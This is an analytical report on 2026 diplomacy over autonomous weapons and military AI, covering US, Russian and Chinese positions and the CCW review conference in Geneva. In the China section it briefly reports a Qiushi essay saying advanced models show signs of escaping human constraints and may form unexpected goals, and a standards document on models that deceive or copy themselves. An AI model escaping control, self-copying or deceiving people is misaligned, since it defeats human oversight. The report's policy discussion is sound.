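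The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version had been publicly reported by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest known. Trump also ordered a review every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. This weakens the case for waiting until the technology settles, because rules can be revised each year as it changes, and the parties to a treaty could also meet to revise its terms.

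Congress may want firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the review process into law and require a way to intervene or stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. It would also forbid autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. The office that would check whether the weapons work as intended faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

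### "Responsible use" as the alternative to a treaty

Until 2025 the United States offered other governments an alternative to a new treaty. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, it announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states eventually endorsed. They pledged to review the legality of military AI, train the people who use it, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own principles, under which AI should be "traceable", "reliable" and "governable". The first draft also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version of November 2023 left that out.

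Unlike Austria or the Holy See, the declaration's supporters see the danger in a poorly tested system or a careless user, so their remedy is good practice within each army. This is the risk language that some securitization theorists prefer. Testing and training could prevent accidents with or without a treaty, and a government can start on them at once. But an army could follow every point in the declaration and still send out drones to hunt soldiers without further human approval.

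The Hague summit was the first in a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
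| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of 85 taking part | No | No |

The organisers did not invite Russia to The Hague. The two host countries also proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States voted in favour that year but joined the opposition in 2025, objecting to what it saw as a path towards global governance.

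Human rights groups had long complained that voluntary principles were too weak, and the American reversal gives them a good example. Within about a year, Washington went from being a leading sponsor of "responsible use" to opposing a resolution on the subject. Leaving a treaty would have been harder, though possible. When five European states near Russia moved to leave the landmine ban in 2025, they had to give formal notice and wait six months.

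The United States had also defended the CCW for years against proposals to negotiate elsewhere. In its contribution to the Secretary-General's 2024 report, it called the CCW's expert group "the best opportunity to advance international efforts". Before Trump returned to office, the United States supported slow multilateral work on non-binding rules. The president's memorandum of June 2026 doesn't mention that work.

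### Trump and the lead over China

Trump's memorandum keeps part of the humanitarian argument by promising precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. It also requires AI that people can monitor and correct. But its main purpose is to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It says that bureaucracy under previous administrations slowed the adoption of AI, and that competitors use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It treats the competitors' conduct as a reason to move faster, though a supporter of a treaty might cite the same conduct as a reason to negotiate limits.

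The memorandum also instructs agencies to prevent companies from disabling an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially changing it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army can't rely on a supplier who might turn off a weapon during a war, but this clause also removes one outside check on how the government uses the technology. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's promises about civil liberties as "lip service".

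On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes another post that mocked fears of robots "marching into our Cities". Trump was responding to warnings about advanced AI and did not mention the Geneva talks.

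Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. AI companies were asking governments to restrain them, which made him suspicious but persuaded Ed Miliband at the Security Council nine days later. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already answered the argument about China. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote that weekend, and he asked for the government's help with international coordination.

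Two weeks later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth learned from Ukraine that armies need a system built for rapid adaptation rather than any particular drone. He wanted operators, engineers and businesses to improve weapons together, with money and decisions closer to the front. Another project announced that day was meant to help achieve "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come".

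An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set out the next steps for the Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is due to start operating by 1 October. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on stopping drones than the drones cost. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers.

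Meanwhile, Trump had begun to admit that AI carried some risk. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements" that needed careful management. He went on to oppose regulation, but news reports differ on what kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", and Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) uses "globalist" instead. Either wording implies opposition to a binding treaty, but only "robust" also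 covers strong domestic rules.

In the terms of securitization theory, the American nation is what must be protected, and the threat is a rival's lead. The resulting measures are more exceptional than the treaty Guterres requested, because the Pentagon wants to cut approval steps and is prepared to build a new command without new legislation. Such talk of a race can also make a rival less willing to hold back.

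Arguments from national interest can also support caution. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to object to a hurried update of the directive. Gallego (2026) appealed to American interests rather than to humanity, warning that weakened safeguards could lead American weapons to fire on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, and that those countries might then close their bases or airspace to US forces. An adversary might also trigger such an accident by deceiving a poorly tested system. A government worried about its military position has more reason to listen to this argument than to a warning about the fate of the species, although the argument leads to better testing rather than a treaty.

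### Russia's case

Russia has explained its opposition in working papers for the expert group since 2017. That year it argued that no working examples of these weapons existed, so states would be regulating something they understood only roughly. It also feared that restrictions would hold back civilian technology, because developers use the same components for both. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that autonomous weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer mistakes. The two positions are partly compatible if the second was a prediction about future weapons, but the claim that no working examples exist has become harder to defend. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose its own targets, although this is an enemy's account and does not prove that the drone has killed anyone that way.

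Russia, like the United States, considers existing law sufficient. It points to the duty of states to review the legality of new weapons and to the ordinary rules protecting civilians, and sees no need for a separate treaty or a moratorium. It has also described lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, as unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that carries out its missions with no involvement by an operator. Read strictly, this definition could exclude drones that are themselves munitions and explode when they dive on their targets, a kind both sides use in large numbers in Ukraine. It could also exclude any weapon that an operator can call back.

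Russia's diplomats accept that people should keep control of weapons, but they consider the term "meaningful human control" vague and unrelated to law, and complain that it politicises the talks. Russia is worried about who would interpret the term, because if a treaty used it, other governments could accuse Russia of failing to meet a standard that has no agreed meaning. However, armies already apply other vague terms, such as "proportionality".

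Russia has named ways of keeping control that include limits on the types of target, limits on the time and area of an operation, and a human's ability to step in. The Red Cross proposed much the same limits in 2021, but it wants them to be obligations, while Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. Under Russia's approach, outsiders would have no agreed standard for judging a Russian drone strike that killed civilians, beyond the general laws of war, which Russia is already accused of breaking in Ukraine.

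The United States and Russia support similar conclusions without cooperating closely. The United States spent years promoting voluntary rules that Russia refused to accept. It had abandoned much of that effort by the treaty conference of November 2026, where both countries still resisted binding rules.

Israel agrees with the United States on most points. It considers existing law sufficient, expects autonomy to make some attacks more precise, and opposes a treaty. It also makes the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives on them without further orders. India, which has bought Harpys, calls a binding treaty premature and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW. It endorsed neither the Hague call nor the Seoul blueprint. When India objected to stigmatising a technology, over nuclear command, it echoed the United States, which ended its 2018 paper by urging states to encourage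 these technologies instead of trying "to stigmatize or ban" them. But India has softened its votes at the General Assembly since 2023, while Israel and the United States have hardened theirs.

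## China: warnings about human survival and a narrow definition of banned weapons

The United States and Russia consider existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons. Since 2018, China has offered to ban some of them by treaty, and it often describes AI as a danger shared by all humanity. But no army is known to have the weapons China would ban, and few would want them, so China's own programmes could continue unchanged.

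### Humanity as a community with a share in AI

President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, three months after China's "runaway horse" warning to the Security Council. The initiative described AI governance as a task for all countries that bears on the future of humanity. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes several of its proposals, including testing AI systems according to their level of risk and discussing an international institution under the UN. Another aim was that "no country should be left behind".

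The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025, treats AI as a global public good and deals mainly with civilian matters such as infrastructure, data and technical standards. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains the related slogan "AI safety is a global public good" as an argument against letting a few nations monopolise the governance of risk. Most of these texts describe humanity as a community that deserves a fair share of AI and is wronged by being excluded.

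Officials responsible for domestic security worry about social and political stability instead. In September 2026, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026). That week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that did not mention extinction. His main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, followed by cyberattacks. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power, which is a political threat rather than a threat to human survival.

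### The *Qiushi* essay

Two months later, a Party journal did mention human survival. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that a major risk to human survival might even arise.

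The essay appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. *Qiushi* regularly prints Xi's speeches, and officials read it to learn how the leadership thinks. An article there shows what people are allowed to say in official settings, but it isn't law and doesn't bind China's diplomats in Geneva.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also gives some reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and Qing Yuan did not ask anyone to slow down. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

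The warning takes up one sentence, after mentions of deepfakes and attacks on water and power systems. Party publications had also been inconsistent. In June, Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), which *Qiushi*'s website also carried, had called panic about machines replacing humans a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgment. It described AI as a tool with no consciousness of its own. But the editors evidently stood by the November sentence, because *Qiushi*'s *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article for the website, repeated it on 27 November.

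Qing Yuan also wrote about weapons, and disagreed with Washington and Moscow about them. Qing Yuan argues that armies are deploying autonomous platforms faster and that an algorithm's misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict. Existing international law, in Qing Yuan's view, is poorly suited to these weapons and leaves it unclear in some cases who is guilty of a war crime. Austria could have used the same arguments to call for a treaty, but Qing Yuan asked for "long-term dialogue" on autonomous weapons and recommended that governments first build trust on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

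The essay's version of the race argument has only one side racing. Qing Yuan blamed "individual countries", a phrase Chinese officials commonly use for the United States, for imposing export controls, forming exclusive clubs and treating everything about AI as a security matter. According to the essay, this had reduced trust between the great powers and made cooperation on military AI difficult. This criticism fits awkwardly with the essay's warning about human survival, which also treats AI as a security matter. That warning is the closest any of the three largest military powers has come to macrosecuritization, but the first measures the essay proposes are ordinary diplomacy.

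### Five conditions for a ban

In Geneva on 13 April 2018, China's delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed China as one of four additions to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then had 26 names. But the delegation stressed that it meant only use, so the ban would have left every country free to develop and produce the weapons. Elsa Kania's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CNAS, 2018) points out that the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day.

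A ban on use alone is a weak restraint, because an army that owns a weapon and has trained with it can break the ban within hours. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but its parties kept stockpiling them for decades. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which China uses as its model, prohibits using or transferring the lasers but does not mention making them.

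China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons narrows its offer further. A few days before the announcement, China had released a position paper listing five features of these weapons, a list that Kania, writing in Lawfare, considered very narrow. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same five features to define "unacceptable" weapons. Only weapons with all five would have the "anti-human characteristics" that might justify a ban. The Kargu-2, the drone in the UN panel's report on Libya, is a fair test of this definition because it is close to what campaigners fear.

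| Condition | What China means by it | Does the Kargu-2 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable, because people launch it and send it to an area |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Perhaps, if it attacks without a data link |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it is built to look for particular targets |
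| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Nothing suggests that it does |

China's ban would cover only weapons that meet all five of its conditions. The Kargu-2 fails at least two, so it would stay legal even if it hunted people without an operator. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks only radars, would also stay legal. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already break the laws of war, so the ban would mostly prohibit something that is already illegal. A general also seems unlikely to order a weapon that attacks anybody, can't be switched off and changes its behaviour in ways its makers did not foresee.

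Researchers quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on an internet forum, interviewed several Chinese delegates who did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to exist soon, especially in the United States. But such weapons meet only the second condition and perhaps the third. If the delegates are worried about such weapons, they could drop the last two conditions from the definition.

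China wants to regulate the remaining weapons. It calls a weapon "acceptable" if it is always under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it can distinguish civilians from fighters and otherwise comply with the laws of war. Austria's proposed treaty has a similar structure, but under China's proposal each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so there would be no binding rules for these weapons.

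The two categories also leave a gap. A drone that attacks only soldiers in uniform but can't be recalled doesn't count as unacceptable, since it kills selectively, or as acceptable, since nobody can suspend it. Many of the weapons now in dispute could fall into this gap, and the 2022 paper has no rule for them. China asked countries to show more restraint in research and development, which goes beyond its 2018 position, but it also argued that general prohibitions might undermine legitimate defence and the peaceful use of technology.

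### China's position in 2026

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, looked ahead to the 2026 review conference. Much of it is about help with clearing landmines. On autonomous weapons, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum, supported decisions by consensus, and wanted a balance between "legitimate military security needs" and humanitarian concerns. It hoped for substantive progress "as soon as possible" but did not ask for a treaty.

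In 2026 China again declined to endorse a summit text on military AI, and in September it let the draft elements pass in Geneva. Both steps were largely consistent with its record of abstaining on Austria's resolutions three years running and keeping to the CCW throughout. Its language about a treaty has weakened, however. In 2018 it expressed a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol, in 2022 it suggested that the international community "could consider" working towards one, and its 2025 paper doesn't mention one. That paper is short and covers the whole convention, so the omission doesn't prove that China has withdrawn the offer.

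A possible change came from outside the Geneva talks. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Trump announced that the two had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs recounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions. That agreement would be broader than Xi's 2024 statement with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But China's own short record of the meeting gives few further details.

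### The same words in three sets of documents

Like China, other governments use shared words for different purposes. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) examines why governments that all talk about safety and risk write such different rules. It compares official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and Xi's 2023 initiative.

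They treated each set of texts as a network of terms. A program moved a window of 15 words through the text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Guo and Zhang then calculated three measures. Degree centrality is the share of other terms to which a term is linked, which they took as a sign of what a government sees as the problem. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with terms that are themselves well connected, and they used it to find the main tools of enforcement. The third, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two terms appear together than chance would predict:

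NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)

p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows containing each term, and p(x,y) is the share containing both. The result is 0 if the terms are unrelated and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if each term is in 10% of the windows and they appear together in 5%, the NPMI is about 0.54.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
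| Highest degree centrality | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| Closest term to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as part of the social order that the state must keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things, so technical adjustments alone can't align their rules.

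The evidence is uneven. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the EU texts, but "robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American ones, the number a single use would produce. The Chinese result for "stability" rests on 135 windows, or about nine uses. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so some of the fusion of the two that Guo and Zhang attribute to the Chinese state comes from the language. The type of document also affects the results, because a law on product approval will naturally mention conformity assessment. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts may differ from what officials do.

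The result for China nevertheless fits Chen Yixin's essay, in which safety means social stability. It explains the weapons talks less well, because the disagreement there is about which weapons to give up. Diplomats in Geneva understand China's five conditions, and many object because the resulting ban would cover almost nothing.

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin found that experts in the two countries were already using similar language about extreme risks. They searched for public statements using the Chinese terms for artificial general intelligence, existential risk and alignment, and prioritized officials and academics likely to advise them. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had warned that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. In one document,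 a Chinese standards body wanted companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves, although the document also covered content that might incite people to overthrow the socialist system.

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so their collection can't show how common the view was. They described the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk as an influential minority. But their collection shows that the idea had circulated among Chinese scientists for years, so *Qiushi* didn't invent its warning for the diplomacy of 2026. That January, the Party's main newspaper had also printed Peng Fei and Zeng Yi's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with Zeng about superintelligence.

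### Sincere or tactical?

There is good evidence that China uses warnings about human survival for diplomatic advantage. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, interprets China's 2021 paper on military AI as an attempt to look like a responsible power. Talk of a common danger also supports China's complaint about export controls and appeals to developing countries that want a larger say. The Tsinghua essay treats such slogans, including China's, as competing narratives and notes that the American emphasis on existential risk draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems.

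The *Qiushi* essay came out on the day the review conference opened and three days before Xi met Trump. The journal appears on the 1st and 16th of every month, so the date alone is little evidence of deliberate timing. The essay does suggest real concern, because a government trying only to impress foreigners would have little reason to explain the danger in Chinese to its own officials.

A government can worry about AI without slowing its development. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) concluded that the Party-state now sees general AI as attainable and necessary. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. A leadership that expects AI to be powerful enough to threaten its rule may still want to have it before its rivals do.

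Both readings are probably right, but they apply to different subjects. On advanced AI, Chinese scientists and officials seem genuinely worried, first about social disorder and more recently about human survival. On autonomous weapons, the diplomatic reading is stronger, because China did not offer in its published papers from 2018 to 2025 to drop the conditions that a banned weapon must kill indiscriminately and be able to evolve. Dropping them would have shown that China was concerned enough to accept a disadvantage, since its ban would then cover any lethal weapon that acts without human control and that nobody can stop, including some that armies might want to build.

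## The November 2026 treaty conference in Geneva

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold a review conference about every five years. The 2021 conference ended without a mandate for treaty talks on autonomous weapons. The next opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, after a year of unusually strong warnings about AI. It is a fair but imperfect test of what such warnings can achieve in a negotiation. Because the parties decide by consensus, speakers had to persuade even the least willing government.

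### The text of September

The conference had a draft to start from, a set of "elements" for a future instrument that the expert group had worked on for three years. According to Automated Decision Research, the group's Dutch chair kept revising a rolling text. The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the discussion on the day before adoption, illustrates how such a text shrinks.

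The chair deleted one paragraph and told delegates that the problem was its verb. Some governments refused "shall" because it sounds like treaty language, while "should" would have made states' existing obligations look optional. The chair suggested that the paragraph might return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, Austria because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer of these weapons and the risk that they reach people who should not have them.

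Delegates accepted what remained of the text for opposite reasons, since a government could support it either as a first step towards a treaty or because it was not a treaty. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Austria said much the same. Portugal asked delegates to be flexible because they were "not negotiating a treaty", and France reminded them that the text only compiled elements that might later go into an instrument.

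The fullest press account of the conference, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), also summarises the version the experts adopted. That version describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a weapon combined with technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. It excludes systems where the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. Under it, states should limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. They should also be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias.

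These measures resemble the limits that the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed in 2021. But in a working paper for the conference, the ICRC objected that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict, and had mostly confirmed general principles of the laws of war. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users can't predict had broad support but did not reach the final text.

China did not block the description, although it leaves out conditions from China's own list, such as indiscriminate killing. China gave up little by doing so, because the description settles which weapons the talks are about and nothing in the text bans them.

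### What governments proposed

In New York the same month, ministers and UN officials at a forum on autonomous weapons called on states to start negotiating a binding instrument at the November conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) lists the forum's sponsors as six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC, the institute itself and The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. The institute's director had called the CCW "a dead end" two years earlier, so by supporting talks in Geneva the institute was giving the CCW one more chance.

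Governments then submitted written proposals. On 4 November the United States argued for a non-binding text. It said states could apply such a text without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also said no one had shown a need for new legal limits. It wanted a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

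Nine days later Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a new protocol, with a draft ready within a year. They argued that the remaining disagreements should be addressed in negotiations rather than another round of discussion. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument under the convention. Peru wanted two years of work towards a binding protocol, and one conference document contains a plan on that timetable. Britain, France and Germany favoured talks that left the legal form open.

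The table compares three of these plans with the decision, using the figures in 日本時事新聞.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Plan in a conference document | New protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | 2028 | 20 |

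The adopted plan has the same deadline as the slower of the two protocol plans and, like the American plan, provides ten meeting days a year. The experts will therefore meet for less time than they would have under any of the other three plans.

### An opening without an agenda

Russia blocked the agenda at the first session in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers at these meetings include campaign groups and the ICRC. In November 2024, Russia had similarly refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

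The parties did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure in 2026. They also failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference. The official record omits the objectors' names and reasons. People outside the room depend largely on observers to learn who blocked a decision, which may be one reason a government would want fewer observers.

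Guterres addressed the opening session by video. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes his request that delegates "prevent the use and spread of these merciless weapons" and agree on "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Two months earlier he had counted runaway AI among three existential threats, but to the delegates, who could start a treaty, he argued from the laws of war, citing the need to protect civilians and prevent unnecessary suffering.

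Pope Leo had already appealed to the Geneva meeting in a post on 30 October, asking for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life and the use of force (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He also wrote that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose effects nobody can foresee or control. He was writing about AI in general, but unpredictability is also one of the ICRC's two grounds for banning a weapon.

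### Words and positions

Governments' arguments for their plans were drier than the warnings around them. The seven states argued mostly about procedure. Their best-known line came from Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, who said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and added that diplomats are very slow. Schallenberg had made the same complaint in 2024, with a reference to Oppenheimer that Meyer left out. The complaint supports a short deadline, which was the main difference between the seven states' plan and the others.

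The United States talked about flexibility and sparing civilians, and proposed a text that states could change easily. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia said existing law already governs these weapons and pointed to its 2024 working paper, where it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The word "balance" implies that security may sometimes outweigh protection. Each position followed reasonably from the words used to defend it, and none depended on whether humanity might die out.

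The most sweeping language came from outside the negotiation. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the pope and many advocacy groups presented the issue as existential. The Holy See has a seat at the CCW and could in principle have blocked a weak result, but that would have stopped the talks, since the expert group's old mandate ended with the conference.

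The American position moved during the week. The United States had asked for five years and a non-binding text, but it accepted two years and left open whether the text would be binding. Ordinary bargaining explains this well enough. With about a hundred states on the other side, refusing any deadline before 2029 would have left Washington looking isolated, and it could recover anything it had conceded by objecting in 2028. There is no sign that warnings about humanity's future influenced the American decision. They may have helped produce the large majority that Washington faced, but most of those states had wanted a treaty for years.

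### What the mandate says

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but negotiations continued overnight and it finished early on Saturday morning. The decision has five important parts.

The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument. Campaigners noticed that the word "negotiate" is missing, but a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a binding treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one five years later. The CCW parties, however, did not specify that their instrument would be a "convention" or "protocol".

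The new mandate keeps the old phrase about not prejudging the nature of the instrument. Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch statement on the previous mandate, calls that mandate "a carefully crafted formula". The previous mandate asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", while the new one asks for the instrument itself. This is progress because elements are a list of topics with some agreed wording, while an instrument has to work as a whole.

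The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to these weapons and how armies should carry them out. The experts must consider how existing law applies, what measures would help states follow it, and whether states need to codify or develop the law further. The United States and Russia can work comfortably on how existing law applies, while treaty supporters will concentrate on developing it. The experts must also recommend a legal form and say whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, which the old mandate did not require them to do.

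The experts have to agree unanimously on their report, including the recommendation, and by the CCW's usual practice the parties then have to agree unanimously to act on it. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore block one at either stage, and doesn't need to do so before 2028. It also has a reason to keep the talks going until then, because impatient states are less likely to leave while the talks still have a deadline ahead.

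The experts will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. In 2027 they will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and their chair will report on progress to the annual meeting of parties from 10 to 12 November. The final report goes to the annual meeting in 2028. The sums involved are small for a subject that governments describe as one of the great dangers of the age. Ten days of meetings cost an estimated $348,700, and the parties also agreed to pay for one more full-time staff member.

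### Ninety-eight states

The most quoted figure of the week, 98 states in support of a binding instrument, comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count the campaign published midway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation commits a government to very little, and the campaign may have counted some states as supporters because they did not object.

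The campaign has an interest in a high number, but the Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* gives a similar one, saying that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban. If all 98 countries are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its 128 members.

The 66 parties counted in August and the 70 or more in September were states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. A government may want a treaty while disliking that draft, so the higher November count does not necessarily mean that support grew by half in three months. A safer comparison is with the General Assembly, where 163 states voted in October for a resolution asking the CCW to move on to negotiations, with five against and nine abstentions. Both figures show a large majority, though neither was large enough in Geneva.

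### "Half full or half empty"

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called it a "significant step forward". According to the Russian agency Sputnik (*各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议*, 2026), Thöni expected the next stage to establish which weapons the laws of war should prohibit and which they should only regulate. Austria and the ICRC have long wanted this two-part structure. However, a list of weapons that the laws of war already forbid would also fit his description and would add little to existing law.

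Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group for international law, accused states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle was disappointed that the conference had not acted as urgently as the technology requires.

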